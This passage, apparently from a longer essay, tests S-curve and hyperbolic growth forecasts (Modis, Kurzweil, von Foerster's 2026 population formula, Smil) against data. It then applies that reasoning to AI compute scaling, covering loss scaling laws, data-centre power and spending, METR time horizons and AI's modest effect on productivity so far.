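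For microchips, this implied that Moore's law had at most three doublings left. Modis drew an S-curve that levelled off below 10 billion transistors per processor by the late 2020s. AMD's Epyc processor already had 39.5 billion in 2019, spread over several dies. Each of the two dies in NVIDIA's Rubin now has at least sixteen times as many transistors as his ceiling.

The rule about seedlings did even worse. Computers were already changing offices and factories in 1993, when Intel's leading processor had less than 1/100,000 as many transistors as Rubin. A technology can be useful long before it nears its ceiling, so its importance is a poor guide to how much it can still grow.

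Modis makes a better point about envelopes, which he says are S-curves too. In his model, the smaller S-curves inside an envelope last longest around its midpoint and get shorter towards its end. A worker who loads computers onto trucks and sees the model names change three times as often as before could infer that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. Kurzweil takes shorter intervals between breakthroughs as a sign of acceleration. In Modis's table, the cycles are equally short near the beginning of the envelope, so an observer can't tell from short intervals alone whether the envelope is near its beginning or its end, and would also need to know whether longer cycles had come before.

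Modis collected 302 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, and grouped them into 28. Kurzweil used them in a central chart. An exponential curve fitted to the change each milestone brought predicted more milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. A logistic curve put the next milestone in 2033. Events have ruled out the exponential forecast but have not confirmed the logistic one. An acquaintance once told Modis that he should have included Facebook, but Modis suspects that recent milestones may only seem crowded together because people remember more of what happened lately.

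Saturation would not necessarily prevent a singularity in Kurzweil's sense, either. Modis expects computing power to level off at least 25 orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's figure of 10^50 calculations per second, because people will stop wanting more. Computers could still reach as much as 10^25 calculations per second, equal to a billion human brains by Kurzweil's measure.

### The singularity of 13 November 2026

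Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, used a formula to calculate that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the choice of day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The formula itself was a serious fit to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ.

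Population models usually assume that crowding slows growth, which produces a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the opposite for people, who can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population becomes better at overcoming natural limits. If the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population, the result is hyperbolic growth. Their fitted formula was

N = C/(T − t)^k

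with C = 179 billion, T = 2026.87 and k = 0.99. The typical error was only 7 percent, and the researchers gave a margin of 5.5 years either way for the date. They added that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations and World Bank figures.

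| Middle of year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Yearly growth implied by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 | 29% |

Growth in the real population peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and fell to about 1.3 percent by 2000. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) notes that the equation was still on track in 1973. The mechanism had failed by the late 1970s, when growth dropped below the rate the formula required. The total had been running ahead of the curve and did not fall below it until the 1990s, so a forecaster who watched only the total would have noticed the break some fifteen years late.

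Population growth slowed because people in richer countries, and then in most others, chose to have fewer children, not because food or space ran out. Smil usually describes growth ending in other ways, and nothing in the population figures up to 1960 pointed to this one.

Yakovenko finds that a similar hyperbola, reaching infinity in 2030, fits population data from 1700 to 2000 well. He replaces it with a curve that levels off, with population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030. But the population was already 8.06 billion in 2023 and has been growing by about 70 million a year, so it has probably passed the new curve's maximum too early for that forecast to be right.

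The failure of the population formula is only partial evidence against Kurzweil. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* shows that his series of milestones fits almost the same kind of hyperbola, which reaches infinity in about 2029. But Kurzweil calls it "utterly invalid" to extend the milestone chart this way, because both of its axes are logarithmic. He allows such an extension only when the time axis is linear, as in his chart of computing. The formula's failure is a reason for caution about any growth that depends on feedback, because a long and close fit cannot show that the feedback will continue.

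### Turning money into researchers

The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *1960* (2019) argues that the feedback could return. In his account, more people made more discoveries, which in turn supported more people. The world economy doubled faster and faster until about 1960, when falling birth rates ended this feedback. AI could restore it because a richer economy could run more AI researchers, whose discoveries would make it richer still, without needing a larger human population.

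The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has described a similar loop for the whole economy, in which a larger economy has more capacity to innovate and so may double sooner. It also notes the awkward consequence that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

How soon that date arrives depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose the growth rate g rises in proportion to the size of the economy raised to some power p. For any p above zero, the formula reaches infinity after 1/(p × g) years. With growth of 3 percent a year and p equal to 1, close to von Foerster's value, that takes 33 years. With p equal to 0.1, it takes more than 300. If p is zero, growth is exponential, and if p is negative, the growth rate falls. Alexander acknowledges that discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which lowers p. Even if AI researchers close the loop, the feedback could therefore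 be too weak to bring about anything like a singularity this century.

The historical evidence for a break in 1960 is also less clear than Alexander's chart suggests. He plotted the economy's doubling times against years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the most recent decades. When a reader counted back from 2050 or 2100 instead, a straight line also passed fairly close to the most recent points.

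Even a strong loop would run into physical limits. In the old one, population could not grow faster than people could have children. Software can be copied in minutes, but each copy needs a chip and electricity, so the new loop could go no faster than companies can build chip factories and power stations. Smil's gains of 1.5 to 3 percent a year are gains in the efficiency of machines. They do not measure how fast the loop could go, because an industry can also expand by building more machines.

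## What saturation implies for AI compute scaling

Smil's comments on AI concern its usefulness and its electricity supply. In his essay for Pictet, he responds to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that AI "will save the world". He asks readers to list what matters most to them and consider what AI will do about it within five or ten years. His own list, chosen for the number of lives at stake, is eliminating nuclear weapons, developing Africa's economies and ending malnutrition. He does not expect large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to bring "fundamental transformations in society, crime, or politics". His list is a hard test because politics and poverty hold back all three goals at least as much as missing knowledge does. A technology could fail that test and still change medicine, engineering and office work.

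Smil gave figures for electricity demand in a webinar for Spain's Bankinter foundation, which published a summary titled *Vaclav Smil: The Energy Reality Behind AI's Big Promises*. In the most cited scenarios, the United States adds about 50 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, enough for fifty cities of a million people, and the world adds about 100. Smil regards five-year forecasts as highly speculative. Nobody knows how much more efficient chips and software will become, and he thinks a significant part of the expected demand is hype.

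He also doubts that new power sources can arrive in time. Companies can install gas turbines within months, but he thinks there is too little spare gas for such fast growth. No small modular reactor operates commercially in the West. According to the summary, 50 gigawatts would take thousands of 50-megawatt reactors. The correct number is one thousand, which is hardly more realistic by 2030.

None of this is a forecast that AI will stop improving. Smil does not analyse the scaling laws on which many AI forecasts rest, so the calculations below take his general argument about ceilings further than he does.

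### From computing power to better predictions

People who argue for continued AI progress usually assume that training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, will keep growing by a steady factor each year. They then use a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier models, to predict how much that growth will lower pretraining loss.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of this number over a long text. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69,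 and a probability of one quarter would give a loss of 1.39.

No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The scaling law therefore describes the reducible loss L, the part above that minimum:

L = A·C^(−α)

C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. With α at 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, ten times as much compute lowers L by 21 percent. If compute grows by a factor g each year, L falls at a continuous rate of α × ln g. That rate is about 14 percent a year if compute quadruples annually and 7 percent if it doubles. Slower growth in compute slows progress in proportion, as long as nothing else improves. Even steady growth brings smaller absolute gains each year, because L falls by the same percentage of a smaller amount.

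Better methods and data can make up part of a shortfall. If they make each operation worth *a* times as much every year, the rate becomes α × (ln *g* + ln *a*). *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimated these gains by training small models with each year's public training recipes on each year's public datasets, from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year.

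Combined with fourfold growth in compute, that would account for a little under a third of the fall in loss. If compute stopped growing, progress would continue at roughly a third of its former speed. That figure could be too high or too low. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, very little by current standards, and scored their models on fairly easy question-and-answer tests instead of loss. Researchers also need computers to find better methods, so a halt in compute growth would probably slow that work too.

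### Power and money

Recent plans for data centres go well beyond the 50 gigawatts in Smil's webinar. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that American companies will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. Investment would average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country spent on canals, railways or electrification during their booms. Chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of the cost. Supplies of some parts are already tight. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that data-centre demand has pushed up the price of memory chips.

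Money may run short before power does. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. He projects a total of $10.3 trillion over eight years. That averages $1.3 trillion a year, about 1.6 times what he expects the five companies to spend in 2026, though the two figures cover somewhat different investments. If the companies' spending instead doubled every year after 2026, it would reach $6.4 trillion in 2029, close to a fifth of American GDP, so its growth rate has to fall within a few years.

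If spending levelled off, compute would still grow as long as chips kept delivering more operations per dollar. If operations per dollar doubled every two years, roughly the long-run trend on Kurzweil's chart, compute would grow by 41 percent a year. With unchanged methods, loss would then fall at a quarter of the rate that fourfold annual growth in compute produces.

### How much the height of the ceiling matters

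If compute follows a logistic curve, early data reveal very little about its ceiling, but each doubling of the ceiling delays the midpoint by only about one doubling time. When compute grows by a factor g a year, a ceiling m times higher therefore delays the midpoint by

ln m / ln g years.

The table shows the delay in years for three growth rates.

| Growth in compute per year | Ceiling 10 times higher | 100 times higher | 1,000 times higher |
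|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Twofold | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 41 percent | 6.6 | 13.3 | 19.9 |

Assuming fourfold annual growth, the difference between 50 and 183 gigawatts would move the midpoint by less than a year if power were the only limit. The slowdown would also be quick, with compute going from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling in a little over three years.

This supports Smil's argument. Raising the estimated ceiling on compute a thousandfold delays saturation by only five years, so nobody can dismiss the limits to fast growth as a problem for a distant century. But the same arithmetic weakens any inference that AI is about to stall, because an estimate of the ceiling that is ten times too low also underestimates the compute the largest models will eventually use by a factor of ten. Whether that matters depends on what models can do with ten times the compute,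 which a formula for loss cannot predict.

The bottom row matters if spending levels off first. Growth would then be slower, so compute would take longer to reach its final ceiling, and an error in estimating that ceiling would shift the predicted date of reaching it by many years.

### Whether AI progress is bending

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), is the most detailed public record of pretraining. It reports the loss of the company's base models, which have been through pretraining only, on text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. This means the typical probability that a model gave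 to the correct next piece of text rose by 2 percent a year in the first period and by 17 percent a year in the second.

If compute grows steadily and methods don't change, the scaling law predicts a gradual slowdown rather than a speedup. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, so we can't tell from the data what sped up. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

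One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once that research is used up. The record would then resemble Smil's description of technology as bursts separated by plateaus. It would also show the danger of fitting an S-curve too early, since an analyst who did so at the end of 2025 would have found a plateau and missed the leap that followed.

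The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly due to how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this, but mentions that OpenAI had little test text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which would improve their results on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that the choice of text makes little difference. The losses of 19 models with downloadable weights were closely correlated across web pages, code and miscellaneous writing.

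Pretraining is also only part of AI progress. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the loss curve he published for its models also slopes downward. As an example of what the later stage can add, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a general measure of capability.

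Ivanov used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to estimate how much progress would remain if pretraining loss stopped falling. Among his 19 models, scores at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half the progress (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent) therefore did not depend on lower loss, though closed models may differ. Reinforcement learning also needs chips and electricity, so a ceiling on total compute would restrict that half as well.

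*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested for acceleration more directly. It fitted eight types of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted later results. Progress on three measures had clearly sped up. The best description was one straight line for ordinary models and a second line, two to three times as steep, for models that reason step by step before answering. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, rose at a constant rate.

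The eight curves range from a straight line to hyperbolic growth, and none levels off. The comparison could therefore show that progress had accelerated up to early 2026, but it could not have favoured an S-curve, because none was included. An S-curve still well short of its midpoint would probably have fitted about as well.

### Longer tasks and better experiments

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised estimates, reports that horizons had been doubling every seven months, but every three and a half months among more recent models. In the 1.7 years gained from a tenfold higher compute ceiling, the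 horizon would grow about fiftyfold at the faster pace and sevenfold at the slower one.

The faster pace may not last. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written in 2025, suggested that companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning to the scale of pretraining. Once they reached that scale, the extra growth would end, leaving progress less than a year ahead of the older trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* found that, on Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but neither company sped up twice. When companies each speed up once at different times, the industry can appear to be accelerating continuously.

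In METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still find fast improvement but warn that it is becoming harder to measure. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tests give a misleading picture of real work. He compared horizons projected from test scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For 80 percent reliability, the projections for the same models were 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. He projected a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

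A constant gap of this kind would mostly delay the forecast date, by about a year and a half, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at three and a half months each. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied is more serious, because the gap will keep widening if that continues. Five months at one company is a short record, but it is the clearest sign in these data that progress on practical tasks may lag behind progress on tests.

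AI could also delay a slowdown by making better use of researchers' existing compute. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). This ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

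If compute for experiments were growing fourfold a year, a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency would equal about seven months of growth. Continued doubling of efficiency would add far more, but Sherburn's other measure, the models' final scores, gives less reason to expect it. Those scores show no change of trend and double only every 14.6 months. Both results can be right because, where further experiments add little to a score, a slightly better score corresponds to a large saving in compute. Efficiency can therefore rise quickly while scores improve at the old pace.

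### Advances in mathematics and modest productivity

Smil grants that progress in information has been exceptional, but he separates it from the physical production that supports modern life. Recent progress in AI seems at first to fit this division well. Lorica notes that models improved at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as their pretraining loss fell, and Epoch AI found that progress had sped up in areas including mathematics. These advances go well beyond the rejection letters and imitation Picassos that Smil gave in 2024 as examples of what AI might do.

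The wider economy has changed much less. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent when he includes the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the equipment is imported, which limits the effect on domestic output. These figures measure spending on AI, not what AI adds to other people's work. Furman sees early signs of a productivity gain but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find a small effect so far, and attribute the recent rise in American productivity mainly to causes that predate generative AI.

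This supports Smil's claim that advances in computing do not quickly spread to everything else. It is weaker evidence for his division between information and physical production. Services produce most of American GDP, and many of them consist largely of handling information, so slow growth in total productivity means that AI has not yet transformed offices either. Carollo and colleagues attribute this to most firms using AI lightly or not at all. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover models released since then.

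Epoch AI's findings suggest that AI's progress on a task depends on how easily answers can be checked, rather than on whether the task involves information or physical things. The measures that accelerated concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and so reward a model for correct ones. A legal strategy or a management decision is information too, but no program can check whether it is correct. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google are consistent with this, since the long tasks that models fail there are also digital work. If ease of checking is what matters, AI could improve a chemical process that engineers can simulate accurately sooner than it improves the running of an office, whereas Smil's division implies that offices should change well before chemical plants.
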